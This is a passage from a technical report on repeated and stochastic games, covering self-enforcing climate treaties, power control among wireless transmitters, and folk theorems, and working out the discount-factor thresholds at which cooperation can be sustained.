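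The efficient treaty would raise the world's income, net of climate damage, by only 0.11%. With damage costs five times as high, the gain would be 1.95%, and at δ = 0.995 it would be 9%. The baseline damage costs date from 1995, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating today's stakes.

Unequal damage raises the threshold when two countries have the same straight-line marginal benefit. Suppose a tonne of emissions does 0.9 of damage to one country and 1.1 to the other. Each country's efficient cut is proportional to the damage its emissions do to the other, so the country that suffers less has to cut more. Its threshold is ½ × (1.1/0.9)², or 0.75, while the other's is 0.33. If one country suffers more than 1.41 times as much as the other, no δ below 1 sustains the efficient treaty.

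Payments can solve this problem. If the country that suffers more pays the other at the end of each year in which both have complied, the threshold returns to 0.5. The payment has to cover a third of the recipient's cost of complying. Harstad cites work by Kerr, Lippert and Lou on how such transfers, including transfers of technology, help make a treaty self-enforcing.

Dutta and Radner show that, without payments between two countries, shifting damage from one to the other does no harm at first if equal countries could sustain the efficient treaty. Past a certain point, it lowers their joint welfare. In their calibration for the United States and China, shifting damage costs towards the United States raises China's allowed emissions under the best treaty from 0.772 to 0.813 billion tonnes.

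### The best and worst equilibria

Dutta and Radner also describe the worst equilibrium for a country that breaks the treaty, which is a harsher credible threat than a return to business as usual. The other countries emit heavily for one year, which adds to the stock and harms everyone. After that, the offender has a permanently lower quota, and the others have larger quotas that make up for the bad year.

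With these threats, the best treaty still gives each country a constant emission quota, whatever the stock is, though this result relies on damage being linear. The quota is below business-as-usual emissions at every discount factor, and it equals the efficient rate once δ exceeds some threshold below 1.

The model also has equilibria in which countries base their emissions on the stock. In what Dutta and Radner call a greenhouse trap, countries hold emissions down as long as the stock is below a critical level and return to business as usual once it is higher. Patient countries can sustain this equilibrium without watching one another's emissions. Above the critical level, a country has no reason to cut its emissions alone because it could not bring the stock back down far enough.

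### A punishment that ends

Like the fishers, countries that face permanent punishment have good reason to agree to drop it, and a threat they expect to drop deters no one. *Cooperation on climate-change mitigation* (Mason, Polasky and Tarui, 2017) proposes a temporary punishment instead. In its model, damage also rises faster than the stock of greenhouse gas, so incentives depend on how much gas is already in the air.

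Mason, Polasky and Tarui's 2016 working paper sets out the plan. All countries start by emitting the efficient amount for the current stock. If one country emits a different amount, it must emit much less than its usual share in the next period, while the others emit more to keep total emissions at the efficient level. If every country complies, they all then return to the efficient plan. If any country deviates during the punishment, a new punishment starts against it.

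For the plan to be an equilibrium, no country can gain by breaking the treaty, the offender must prefer accepting its punishment to refusing it, and the other countries must be willing to carry out the punishment. These conditions must hold at every stock the world could reach. In this version of the plan, the offender's condition is the hardest to meet, and if it holds, so do the other two.

The other countries have good reason to go along with the punishment, because they can emit more than the treaty normally allows without raising the stock above its efficient level. The offender accepts it because refusing would bring another punishment and delay its return to normal emissions.

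The scheme is hard to renegotiate because the countries that would have to agree to a pardon gain from the punishment. The offender could offer to pay them for a pardon, since equal cuts cost the group less in total. But the payment would have to cover what the others gain from the punishment, so the offender would still lose something from the breach.

Linear damage and straight-line marginal benefits allow a simple calculation of how much patience this requires. Measure payoffs so that the other countries' efficient cuts are worth 1 to each country and its own cut costs ½. Suppose the offender has to cut s times its usual amount. Since total cuts stay the same, the others' cuts are then worth only (N − s)/(N − 1) to the offender, and its own cut costs s²/2. It accepts if

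s²/2 ≤ δ[½ + s²/2 − (N − s)/(N − 1)].

The left side is what the offender saves by refusing. The bracketed term is the difference between a normal year and a year of punishment. The scheme requires the least patience when s = N + 1, which gives δ* = 1 − 1/N².

| Response to a breach | 2 countries | 4 countries | 8 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual for ever | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One year in which only the offender makes its usual cut | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
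| The same, with a cut large enough that the others do not lose | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| One year with total emissions unchanged | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A single year of punishment can therefore deter as well as permanent punishment. But if more than three countries take part and only the offender makes its usual cut, the others are worse off than if they forgave it at once. To remove their reason to forgive, the offender must make a larger cut, which only a more patient country will accept.

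### When more patience makes the treaty fail

The offender cannot emit less than zero, which limits how severe its punishment can be. With N countries, the scheme works only if the offender can cut its emissions by more than (N + 1)/2 times the efficient cut. For five countries that is three times, so the efficient cut must be less than a third of business-as-usual emissions.

This can make a treaty fail because countries are too patient. In Dutta and Radner's calibration, the efficient worldwide cut is 20% at δ = 0.97 and 39% at δ = 0.995. Five identical countries facing a 20% cut could punish an offender by making it cut five times as much, down to zero emissions. The threshold for this scheme is δ = 0.96, so they are patient enough at δ = 0.97. If they faced a 39% cut, they could not sustain this scheme at any discount factor, but they could still use one of the others in the table.

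Mason and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations with nonlinear damage. In one set of examples with four countries, damage is dS² and d lies between 0.003 and 0.010. The scheme fails when δ is below 0.96 or too close to 1, but works for some values in between. They explain that more patient countries want lower emissions, which makes cheating more valuable.

The more realistic simulations use discount factors from 0.97 to 0.9999. They have six players because China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States produced nearly 70% of carbon dioxide emissions. The outcome depends on γ, the slope of the marginal cost of cutting emissions divided by the slope of marginal damage. Published estimates of γ range from about 12,000 to 184,000. At the low end, marginal damage rises relatively steeply, the efficient cuts are deep, and few discount factors sustain them.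 In that case, the very low discount rates of the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report that called for urgent action, rule out a treaty of this kind.

With a discount rate of 1% a year, the scheme never works for more than eight countries. The formula 1 − 1/N², which ignores the fact that emissions cannot fall below zero, gives a similar limit of ten. These limits apply only to this particular punishment. Mason and colleagues did not look for the harshest credible one, which is hard to calculate when damage is nonlinear.

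A treaty that fails at a low concentration of greenhouse gases can become sustainable at a higher one. In an example with four unequal countries that share the gains equally, every country gains from cooperating at every concentration if the discount rate is 2.5%. At 10%, the two countries whose damage rises slowly relative to their costs no longer gain, so the treaty fails.

### Green technology

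Countries can also invest in clean energy, which Harstad adds to the model. In each period, they first invest and then choose their emissions. They can shirk at either stage, and all return to business as usual from the next stage on. Let k be the ratio of how steeply the marginal cost of clean energy rises to how steeply the marginal benefit of energy falls. The efficient treaty then requires

δ ≥ k/(1 + 2k) when countries choose their emissions, and

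δ ≥ (1 − k)/2 when they invest.

If clean energy is extremely expensive, k is very large and the threshold is 0.5, as before. The threshold falls to 0.4 at k = 2 and to 0.25 at k = ½, where both conditions bind. This is because a country that emits too much also loses the others' investments in clean energy, and one that invests too little faces higher emissions from the others within the same period. If clean energy becomes cheaper still, the threshold rises back towards 0.5. Most of the treaty's benefit then comes from investment, and countries that have already invested can do little before the next period to punish one that hasn't invested enough.

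When countries' patience is below the threshold, the best treaty distorts investment. Where clean energy is expensive, the treaty requires countries to invest more in it than would otherwise be optimal at their permitted emissions, because a country with plenty of clean energy gains less by burning extra fuel. Where clean energy is cheap, the treaty has to limit this investment, because countries that hardly need fossil fuels cannot credibly threaten to burn more of them. For similar reasons, countries may have to limit investment in drilling technology and in adaptation to a warmer climate.

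### Slow responses and changing governments

Whether an annual discount factor of 0.97 is high enough to sustain cooperation depends on how long countries take to notice a breach and respond. If they take ten years, each period lasts ten years, and the relevant discount factor is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. The table shows the highest annual discount rate at which four identical countries can sustain the efficient treaty.

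| Years until the response | Business as usual for ever | One period with total emissions unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.3% |

These rates are net of growth. If benefits and damage grow with national income, as Mason and colleagues assume, future losses count for more. Suppose people discount future consumption at 4% a year, income per head grows by 1.5% and population by 0.82%. The effective discount factor is then 1.0232/1.04, or 0.984, equivalent to a net rate of 1.6%. At that rate, four countries could use the temporary punishment if they responded within a year, but not if they took five years.

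Some breaches may go undetected. If countries detect each breach with probability q and respond to detection by returning to business as usual for ever, Harstad's condition gives a threshold discount factor of 1/(1 + q) for the efficient treaty. The threshold is 0.67 if they detect half of all breaches. Better monitoring therefore allows deeper cuts, and countries that cannot improve their monitoring can agree to smaller cuts.

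Governments may also care little about what happens after they leave office, so fast responses matter most where governments are short-lived. If a government has a 20% chance of losing power each year and ignores everything afterwards, an annual discount factor of 0.97 falls to 0.78. The threat of permanent business as usual can still sustain cooperation at that level if the other countries respond within a year, but over five years the factor shrinks to 0.28.

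A new government may also abandon a treaty that its predecessor had good reason to keep. Suppose each of six countries has a 2% chance a year of electing a government that breaks the treaty whatever the consequences. The chance that all six avoid this for ten years is only 30%, so a treaty that ends permanently after one breach would probably not last the decade. Temporary punishments let a later government return to the treaty after one period of deep cuts.

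A country may prefer never to join an agreement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) notes that agreements covering every country rely on the assumption that any deviation destroys them completely. If the remaining members carry on without the country that left, at most three countries join in Harstad's basic model. Free-riding is much more attractive in this case because the others respond only by cutting emissions somewhat less. Patience thresholds such as 0.5 apply only if the others treat a refusal to join as seriously as a breach.

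Punishing a country by emitting more also leaves lasting damage for everyone. Mason and colleagues suggest that temporary trade sanctions might harm the punishing countries less and so make a treaty easier to sustain.

### Lasting and short-lived pollution in the laboratory

Calzolari and colleagues tested whether people find it harder to cooperate when pollution persists. In Bologna, 180 participants played in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.92. Each participant chose emissions between 1 and 18, which earned them a private, logarithmic benefit and harmed the whole group. Pollution disappeared at once in one treatment, halved every round in another and lasted forever in the third. The experimenters set the damage so that each unit of emissions did the same expected harm in all three treatments. As a result, efficient emissions were 3 and business-as-usual emissions were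 12 in every treatment, and the threshold for sustaining cooperation was 0.28, far below 0.92.

Average emissions were 9.4 with short-lived pollution, 8.8 when it halved and 8.5 when it lasted, but the differences were not statistically significant. Calzolari and colleagues' 2016 working paper describes how emissions changed over time in each case. In the first round, participants emitted 8.3 with short-lived pollution and 6.4 with lasting pollution. Emissions then rose more steeply when pollution lasted or halved, so the early difference disappeared.

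Between 21% and 36% of participants behaved as if they were following a trigger strategy, sharply raising their own emissions after others raised theirs. Where pollution accumulated, emissions were also higher when the stock was higher, even after accounting for the number of rounds played. This resembles a greenhouse trap. But a large stock also means that the group has emitted a lot in the past, so participants may have been reacting to one another's behaviour rather than to the stock.

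## Radio transmitters on channels of changing quality

Phones, sensors and other devices that send on the same frequency interfere with one another. A device that raises its power gets its own messages through more easily but makes it harder for the others to get theirs through. This interference ends as soon as the device stops sending. The state is the quality of each device's channel, which changes as people and vehicles move but does not depend on how much power the devices use. Le Treust and Lasaulce (2010), in *A Repeated Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Decentralized Power Control*, worked out when selfish transmitters that share a receiver will keep their power down.

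### Power, interference and efficiency

Each of K transmitters chooses a power p. The receiver picks up ηp, where the channel gain η measures the quality of that transmitter's channel. Whether the receiver can decode the signal depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR). This is the received power of the signal divided by the sum of the background noise, σ², and the received power of all the other signals:

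SINR = ηp/(σ² + received power of the others).

The payoff is the number of bits delivered per unit of energy, R × f(SINR)/p, where R is the transmission rate and f is the share of data blocks that arrive intact. *Energy-Efficient Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks* (Meshkati, 2007) recommends this measure for networks where energy is limited.

The game can be solved by hand if the success function is f(x) = e^(−c/x), which Le Treust and Lasaulce allow. Here c is larger at higher transmission rates. In the one-shot game, a transmitter that takes the others' power as given does best to aim for an SINR of c. If all do so, each signal arrives with power cσ²/(1 − z), where z = (K − 1)c is the load on the network. This equilibrium exists only if z is below 1. Otherwise, the transmitters keep raising their power in response to one another until they reach the maximum.

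For cooperation, Le Treust and Lasaulce propose an operating point at which all signals arrive with the same power, set at the level that is best for everyone. With this success function the level is cσ², which is also what a transmitter would choose if it had the channel to itself. Relative to the payoff of such a lone transmitter, each player earns

- e^(−z) if all cooperate,
- 1 − z in the one-shot equilibrium, and
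- 1/(1 + z) by cheating while the others cooperate.

With two transmitters and c = 0.5, these payoffs are 0.607, 0.5 and 0.667. Cooperation halves each transmitter's power and raises its efficiency by 21%. But the share of blocks that arrive falls from 37% to 22%, so this kind of cooperation suits a sensor with a small battery better than a phone during a call.

A transmitter can cooperate knowing only its own channel gain, the noise level and the load. To detect cheating, it must also know the total power at the receiver, which it can calculate from its own power, gain and SINR. In the example, the total is 2σ² when both cooperate and 2.25σ² when one cheats. Le Treust and Lasaulce's formula for the cooperative total incorrectly gives 3σ², but a later paper, *Cross-layer distributed power control*, has the correct expression.

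More ambitious plans require more information. *Understanding Game Theory via Wireless Power Control* (Bacci, Sanguinetti and Luise, 2015) gives an example with two transmitters, each sending to its own receiver. The plan that maximises their joint efficiency cuts their powers by 26% and 21% and raises their efficiencies by 3% and 10%, but each transmitter must know every channel gain in the network.

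### The published bound and the exact threshold

Le Treust and Lasaulce weight the payoff in period t by λ(1 − λ)^(t−1). They call λ the discount factor, but it is the probability that the game stops after each period, so δ = 1 − λ in this report's notation. Patient players have a low λ, and the condition for cooperation is an upper limit on λ.

Suppose first that the channels never change, and that any deviation leads to the one-shot equilibrium for ever. The temptation is g = 1/(1 + z) − e^(−z), and the loss per period is ℓ = e^(−z) − (1 − z). Both are multiplied by the transmitter's gain η, because every payoff is proportional to it. The gain therefore cancels, and transmitters with good and bad channels have the same threshold:

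δ* = g/(g + ℓ) = [1 − (1 + z)e^(−z)]/z².

The published bound also allows for gains that vary between η_min and η_max. In the present notation it is

λ ≤ η_min ℓ/(η_min ℓ + η_max g₀), where g₀ = 1 − e^(−z).

Unlike g, g₀ uses the payoff a cheating transmitter would get if all the others were silent. The others are actually still transmitting at the cooperative level, so the bound is sufficient for an equilibrium but stricter than necessary, even when the channels are fixed and η_min equals η_max.

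| Load z | Efficiency gain from cooperation | Exact δ* | δ required by the published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 307% | 0.28 | 0.66 |

At a load of 0.5, players can sustain cooperation even with a 64% chance that the game stops after each period, while the published bound permits only 21%. Cooperation is easier to sustain at heavier loads because the one-shot equilibrium, which serves as the punishment, becomes more wasteful.

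*Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a model by MacKenzie in which users punish for only one period and then lower their power again. In the game here, a one-period punishment requires g ≤ δℓ, or δ ≥ 0.565 at a load of 0.5.

### When the channel is redrawn every period

Now let each gain be drawn afresh every period, independently of the past, and let each transmitter see its own gain before choosing its power. A cooperating transmitter adjusts its power so that its signal always arrives at the agreed strength. The others' gains therefore have no effect on its payoff. Its temptation today is gη, but the expected loss in each later period is ℓη̄, where η̄ is its average gain. The gain no longer cancels, and the condition is hardest to meet when the channel is at its best:

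δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (η_max/η̄) × g/ℓ.

A good channel has the same effect as a boom in the price-setting cartel. If the gain is 1 or 4 with equal probability, the best quality is 1.6 times the average, and at a load of 0.5 the threshold rises from 0.36 to 0.47. The published bound is higher, at 0.94, because it also takes every future channel to be as bad as possible, and so divides η_max by η_min. The exact condition divides η_max by the average, η̄.

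If quality has no upper limit, as in the standard model of Rayleigh fading, where the gain has an exponential distribution, no discount factor below 1 can sustain this profile. At δ = 0.9 and a load of 0.5, a player benefits from cheating only when the gain is more than 15.9 times its average. This happens about once in 8 million periods, but even a state this rare breaks the equilibrium. The players would lose almost nothing by excusing high power in such periods, but the others observe only the total received power, so they cannot distinguish an exceptional channel from ordinary cheating unless the receiver confirms it.

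Le Treust and Lasaulce avoid the problem by assuming that every gain lies between η_min and η_max. They justify the limits by the receiver's sensitivity and the minimum distance between a transmitter and the receiver, and note that their equilibria depend on this assumption. The lower limit matters too, because a transmitter with a gain close to zero would need more power than it has.

The patience these limits imply depends on whether one uses the average or the worst case. Suppose fading follows the Rayleigh model, but gains are limited to between 0.05 and 5 times the original mean, a hundredfold range. At a load of 0.5, the exact threshold is 0.74, while the published bound requires 0.997. The transmitters must expect to interact for about four periods under the exact condition and about 370 under the bound.

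Unbounded channel quality is a problem only because it makes payoffs unbounded. *Cross-layer distributed power control* adds a fixed power, b, that a device uses even when it sends nothing. Efficiency can then never exceed R/b, so the gain from cheating is limited however good the channel becomes. If cooperation gives higher payoffs on average, sufficiently patient transmitters can sustain it without an upper limit on channel quality, although the paper keeps its limits.

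### Simulated gains

Le Treust and Lasaulce's main numerical example has 35 transmitters, blocks of ten symbols and a different success function, f(x) = (1 − e^(−x))¹⁰. A coding technique reduces interference between transmitters by a factor of 128. Maximum power is 0.01 watts, noise is 0.00001 watts, and the largest channel gain is 100 times the smallest.

The game in this example has a known last period. The transmitters cooperate at first and play the one-shot equilibrium in the last 2,852 periods. If one transmitter deviates, the others switch to maximum power. The network's total efficiency, relative to the one-shot equilibrium, rises from 1 in a game of 2,852 periods to about 6 in a game of 15,000. At 1,500 power updates per second, these games last 1.9 and 10 seconds.

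The final phase is long mostly because of worst-case assumptions about the channel. With fixed channels, the same formula would require only about 19 periods. The plan is also not subgame perfect, as Le Treust and Lasaulce acknowledge, because cooperation unravels from a known last period, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the version without a known end, cooperation with the same parameters would multiply efficiency by about 7. Each transmitter would use about a fifteenth of its one-shot power but deliver only 35% of its blocks instead of 76%. The exact patience threshold with fixed channels would be 0.32.

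Cooperation can be sustained in shorter games when the model accounts for fixed power use. In the simulations in *Cross-layer distributed power control*, which also let data arrive irregularly, the minimum length falls from 4,600 to 3,700 periods for three transmitters and from 14,300 to 10,900 for four.

### Who should transmit when channels differ?

The operating point is a poor plan when channels differ, because a transmitter with a bad channel still interferes with one that could use the period much better. In *Implicit cooperation in distributed energy-efficient networks*, Le Treust, Lasaulce and Debbah (2012, first presented in 2010) treat channels that change at every stage as a stochastic game. In their simulations with two transmitters, where one gain is always seven times the other, the joint optimum is clearly better than the operating point. They use a folk theorem to show that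 patient enough players can reach such payoffs, but they do not say how patient the players must be or which strategies would achieve this.

*A Stochastic Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Power Control* (Mériaux, Le Treust and colleagues, 2011) describes a plan for cooperation among transmitters. In each period, the receiver compares groups made up of the transmitters with the best channels and selects the group with the highest total efficiency. Those transmitters use the operating point for a group of their size, and the others stay silent. If any transmitter deviates, all of them play the one-shot equilibrium from then on. In simulations with up to ten transmitters and Rayleigh fading cut off at both ends, this plan was more efficient than either the one-shot equilibrium or letting only the best transmitter send, and its advantage grew with the number of transmitters.

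The plan changes the state in which the incentive constraint binds. Take two transmitters with c = 0.5 whose gains are independently 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the gains are equal, both should send. If they differ, only the better transmitter should send, because the total payoff is then 4, compared with 5 × 0.607 = 3.03 if both send. This plan gives each transmitter an average payoff of 1.76, against 1.52 at the operating point and 1.25 in the one-shot equilibrium.

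The transmitter with the better channel now sends alone, so it has no reason to cheat. The silent transmitter could earn 0.667 by sending, but would lose an average of 0.508 in every later period. The threshold is therefore 0.667/(0.667 + 0.508), or about 0.57, and it is set by the state in which the silent transmitter has a bad channel and the other has a good one. Mériaux and colleagues' sufficient condition requires 0.89. Unlike the 2010 bound, it uses average future payoffs, but it still assumes that a cheating transmitter has the best possible channel and no interference.

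### Noise that looks like cheating

All these thresholds assume that transmitters measure received power without error. Xiao and van der Schaar (2012) object in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* that real measurements contain errors, which trigger punishments when nobody has cheated.

Suppose each period of cooperation has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while real cheating is always detected. With permanent punishment, cooperation continues only if there is no alarm, so 0.95δ replaces δ. *Analysis of Channel Uncertainty in Trusted Wireless Services via Repeated Interactions* (2024) adjusts the discount factor in the same way for the chance that fading wipes out a message. At a load of 0.5 and with fixed channels, the minimum δ for cooperation rises only from 0.36 to 0.38. The main drawback is that cooperation lasts 20 periods on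 average, so transmitters with δ = 0.99 would keep only 17% of the benefit from cooperating. One-period punishments need a δ of at least 0.61 but preserve 95% of the benefit.

Missed cheating affects the threshold more. If the others notice only half of all deviations and there are no false alarms, permanent punishment sustains cooperation only if δ ≥ 0.53. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026) considers users who could lose future access to a frequency for disturbing scientific instruments, and concludes that the threat works only if regulators can reliably detect violations and trace them to the right user. In the power-control game, players can tell from the total received power that somebody cheated but not who, which is one reason the punishment falls on everyone.

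Xiao and van der Schaar instead have users take turns. The users need only a yes-or-no signal that interference has exceeded a limit, and can reach efficient outcomes at discount factors below 1 even if the signal is sometimes wrong. Turn-taking works best when interference is strong. In the two-transmitter game with fixed channels, it yields an average of 0.5 each, which is more than the operating point yields if c is above 0.69. At c = 0.8 the operating point yields 0.45. But strict alternation backed by permanent punishment needs a δ of at least 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the operating point, because a silent transmitter gives up a whole period's payoff while it waits.

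## Which games with changing states have a threshold

In most of the games so far, players can cooperate if they are patient enough. But no discount factor is high enough for transmitters whose channel quality has no upper limit, and a treaty with temporary punishments can fail because countries are too patient. Folk theorems give general conditions under which patience is enough, though they concern which payoffs players can sustain rather than whether a particular plan works. A payoff here is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − δ, which makes it a per-period average, so receiving 1 in every period gives a payoff of 1.

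### What patience guarantees

*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) covers games with finitely many states in which players see the state and one another's actions. A payoff is feasible if some plan produces it, whether or not players have an incentive to follow that plan. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

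The theorem has three conditions. As players become very patient, the feasible payoffs and the minmax payoffs must not depend on the starting state. The set of feasible payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players. Under these conditions, for any payoffs inside this set that give every player more than the minmax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces those payoffs whenever the discount factor is above it.

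The first two conditions prevent a deviation from having lasting effects. A player who deviates may push the game into a different state. If that state offered different payoffs even to very patient players, the planned punishment might no longer be available. The condition on feasible payoffs holds if the players together can move the game from any state to any other. Patient players then lose almost nothing by starting in a bad state, because the time it takes to leave hardly matters to them. The third condition lets players punish one person without punishing everybody. If all players always received the same payoff, for example, rewarding those who carry out a punishment would also reward the offender.

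In the proof that Yamamoto (2019) explains in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, the other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff for T periods and then receive a reward for doing so. They need the reward because punishing may lower their own payoffs. The proof first chooses a T long enough to cancel any gain from deviating, and only then lets δ approach 1, so that players still value the later reward. If T grew while δ stayed fixed, the reward would be too distant to motivate them.

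When the state changes, the harshest strategy against a player is a strategy for the whole infinite game, but the others use it for only T periods. With finitely many states, this makes little difference if T is large enough, because the starting state stops mattering and the offender's average payoff comes close to the long-run minimum.

The two-state donation game, in which the environment is rich only if both players gave in the previous period, meets all three conditions. The players can always restore the rich state together, and either can hold the other's payoff to zero from any state by never giving. Patient players can therefore earn close to the payoff from mutual giving, whatever the two benefits are. However, some plans for mutual giving have no threshold, such as giving in both states when the benefits differ by less than the cost.

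### How patient is patient enough?

The theorem guarantees that a high enough discount factor exists but doesn't give its value. An example adapted from *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) shows how much this leaves undetermined. There are two players, and only the one in charge acts. That player can act selfishly, which gives both players 1, or generously, which gives the other player 3 and the one in charge nothing. After a generous act, the same player stays in charge with probability s.

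Suppose that both are always generous, and that after any selfish act both are selfish for ever. Let G be the value of generosity to the player in charge and B its value to the other player. Then

G = δ[sG + (1 − s)B],

B = 3 + δ[sB + (1 − s)G].

A selfish player gets 1 in this period and every later one, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. The condition G ≥ 1/(1 − δ) simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(2 − s).

The threshold is 0.67 if s is 0.5, 0.91 if s is 0.9 and 0.99 if s is 0.99. It rises with s because the player in charge has to wait longer for the favour to be returned. By the theorem, patient players can each get almost the efficient payoff of 1.5 in all three cases, but the theorem does not give the threshold.

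### When players cannot see one another's actions

In the original version of this example, the players see only who is in charge next, not whether an act was generous. The player in charge stays in charge with probability 0.9 after a generous act and 0.1 after a selfish one, so a change is evidence of selfishness. Hörner and colleagues show that sufficiently patient players can still get payoffs close to 1.5 each. If the two probabilities were equal, the players could infer nothing about the act from the next state, and selfishness would be the only equilibrium at any δ.

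Their general theorem covers games in which everyone sees the state and a public signal that depends on the actions. Each action a player could take must lead to a different pattern of signals or movements of the state, or some deviations would go unnoticed. Deviations by one player must also look different from deviations by another. Otherwise players have to punish everybody, as in the power-control game, and false alarms waste some of the gains from cooperation. If players can tell who probably deviated, they can instead shift payoffs from that player to the others, which wastes none of the gains.

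Hörner and colleagues also describe what very patient players can achieve when these conditions fail. For each possible way of weighting the players' payoffs, they calculate the highest weighted sum that incentives allow. Players can adjust future payoffs in response to signals, but these adjustments must never add up to a net gain when the state returns to where it started. Otherwise the calculation could include promised gains that never have to be delivered.

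One of their results concerns states that change regardless of what players do, as demand does. If the signals depend only on the current state and actions, the payoffs that very patient players can reach depend on how often each state occurs in the long run, not on the order of the states. Persistence therefore matters only for players of limited patience. In the duopoly with booms and slumps, persistence changed the threshold for full collusion, but it does not affect what firms can earn as δ approaches 1.

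Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) independently proved a similar theorem in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, and both papers appeared in journals in 2011. Their proof follows the players' incentives from one visit to a state to the next. Players ignore the signals in between, and what they observed determines their payoffs once the state returns. This works because the game is irreducible, which means that no single player can stop the others from eventually moving it from any state to any other.

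A game in which demand changes independently of the players' actions is irreducible as long as every level of demand can recur. The two-state donation game is not irreducible, because one player can keep the environment poor forever by never giving. But it still has a folk theorem, so irreducibility is sufficient for one but not necessary. Irreducibility rules out the case in which one player makes a change that nobody can undo.

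### When patience destroys cooperation

Suppose that two firms share a market and each earns 1 per period. Either firm can give up one period's profit to develop a product that captures the whole market from the next period on. It then earns 2 for ever, while its rival earns 1 in the current period and nothing afterwards. The firms cooperate if neither develops the product. Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) and deviation 2δ/(1 − δ), so a firm holds back if

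1 ≥ 2δ, or δ ≤ 0.5.

At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 1.67 and deviation is worth 1.33. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 2.5 and deviation is worth 3. The incentive condition is the same as in an ordinary repeated game, g ≤ δℓ/(1 − δ), but both the temptation g and the loss ℓ are now −1. Deviating lowers a player's payoff today and raises it later, so it becomes more attractive as players become more patient.

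Threats cannot help, because once one firm has captured the market, the firms have nothing left to decide. Sharing profits differently does not help either. For both firms to hold back, each must expect at least 2δ/(1 − δ), or 4δ/(1 − δ) together, but their total profit cannot exceed 2/(1 − δ).

Suppose a fair coin decides which firm wins the market if both invest at the same time. Each firm then expects to earn δ/(1 − δ). For δ above 0.5, this is more than the 1 it would earn by letting its rival win, so the only equilibrium is for both to invest immediately. On average, each firm earns a fraction δ of what it would have earned by cooperating, or 60% at δ = 0.6.

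Irreversible change does not always have this effect. Fishers who value every tonne equally can wipe out their stock permanently, but patience still helps them cooperate because extinction hurts the deviator too. As δ approaches 1, only long-run payoffs matter, so patience supports cooperation if deviating leaves the deviator worse off in the long run and destroys it if the deviator ends up better off.

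If the change is temporary, very patient firms can cooperate again. Suppose that in each period after a capture, the loser re-enters with probability p and the firms share the market equally once more. They threaten that after any capture, both will race for the market whenever they share it. Let R be the value of starting a race and W the value of having just captured the market. Then

R = δ/[(1 − δ)(1 + pδ)],

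W = (2 + δpR)/[1 − δ(1 − p)].

A firm holds back if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ δW. When δ is below 1/(2 − p), the firms would not want to carry out this threat, but they do not need it, because capturing the market then costs more than it brings in.

| Chance per period that the loser re-enters | Cooperation is sustainable up to | and again from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.989 |
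| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | every δ | |

At p = 0.1, firms with δ = 0.3 cooperate because they do not value future profits enough to invest. Firms with δ = 0.9 do, and the threat of later races is not enough to deter them, so they cannot sustain cooperation. When δ is above 0.989, firms can cooperate again because the cost of repeated races outweighs the temporary gain from investing. No other threat would sustain cooperation at the values of δ in between, because racing is the worst that one firm can do to the other.

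For any p above 0, the firms keep returning to a shared market whatever they do. Hörner and colleagues note that one state that keeps recurring whatever the players do is enough to make the long-run payoffs independent of the starting state. A threshold in the usual sense then exists, although it may be too close to 1 to have any practical meaning.

### When equilibrium payoffs never settle

Some games with irreversible moves have neither an ordinary threshold nor a reversed one. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) gives an example with two players who see everything. Player 1 can end the game at the start with permanent payoffs of (1/2, 0). Otherwise, player 2 can end it with permanent payoffs of (0, 1/2). If neither does, they reach a state where they can receive (1, 0) for as long as they like and then switch permanently to (0, 1). If they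 fail to coordinate the switch, both get −1 forever.

Each player continues to the last state only if it is worth at least 1/2. Since the two payoffs there never add up to more than 1, each player must get exactly 1/2. Player 1 earns 1 − δᴺ if they switch after N periods, so they need

δᴺ = ½.

This condition has a solution in whole periods only if δ is 0.5, 0.707, 0.794, 0.841 and so on. At these values the players can reach the last state and earn 1/2 each, but at any other value player 1 ends the game immediately and player 2 gets nothing. The values in this sequence get arbitrarily close to 1, so the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps changing however patient the players become.

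The failure depends on very small differences in payoff. At δ = 0.99, switching after 69 periods gives the players 0.5002 and 0.4998, so player 2 would gain less than 0.0002 by ending the game early. Renault and Ziliotto point out that both players would get 1/2 at every δ if a public coin toss in the last state decided which of them gets 1 for ever. Small changes to the payoffs also remove the problem, though not in a second example of theirs.

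The failure is more serious in their hidden stochastic games, in which players see each other's actions but receive only imperfect public signals about the state. They construct a symmetric game with 13 states, four actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The players always know their current payoffs but not exactly how the state will change. With one choice of numbers, both players' equilibrium payoffs lie between 0.25 and 0.35 at some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others, and both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1. Equilibrium payoffs still jump between low and high ranges if the players can use coin tosses or a mediator, or if the game's payoffs change slightly. Knowing that the players are extremely patient is therefore not enough to predict even roughly how well they will do.

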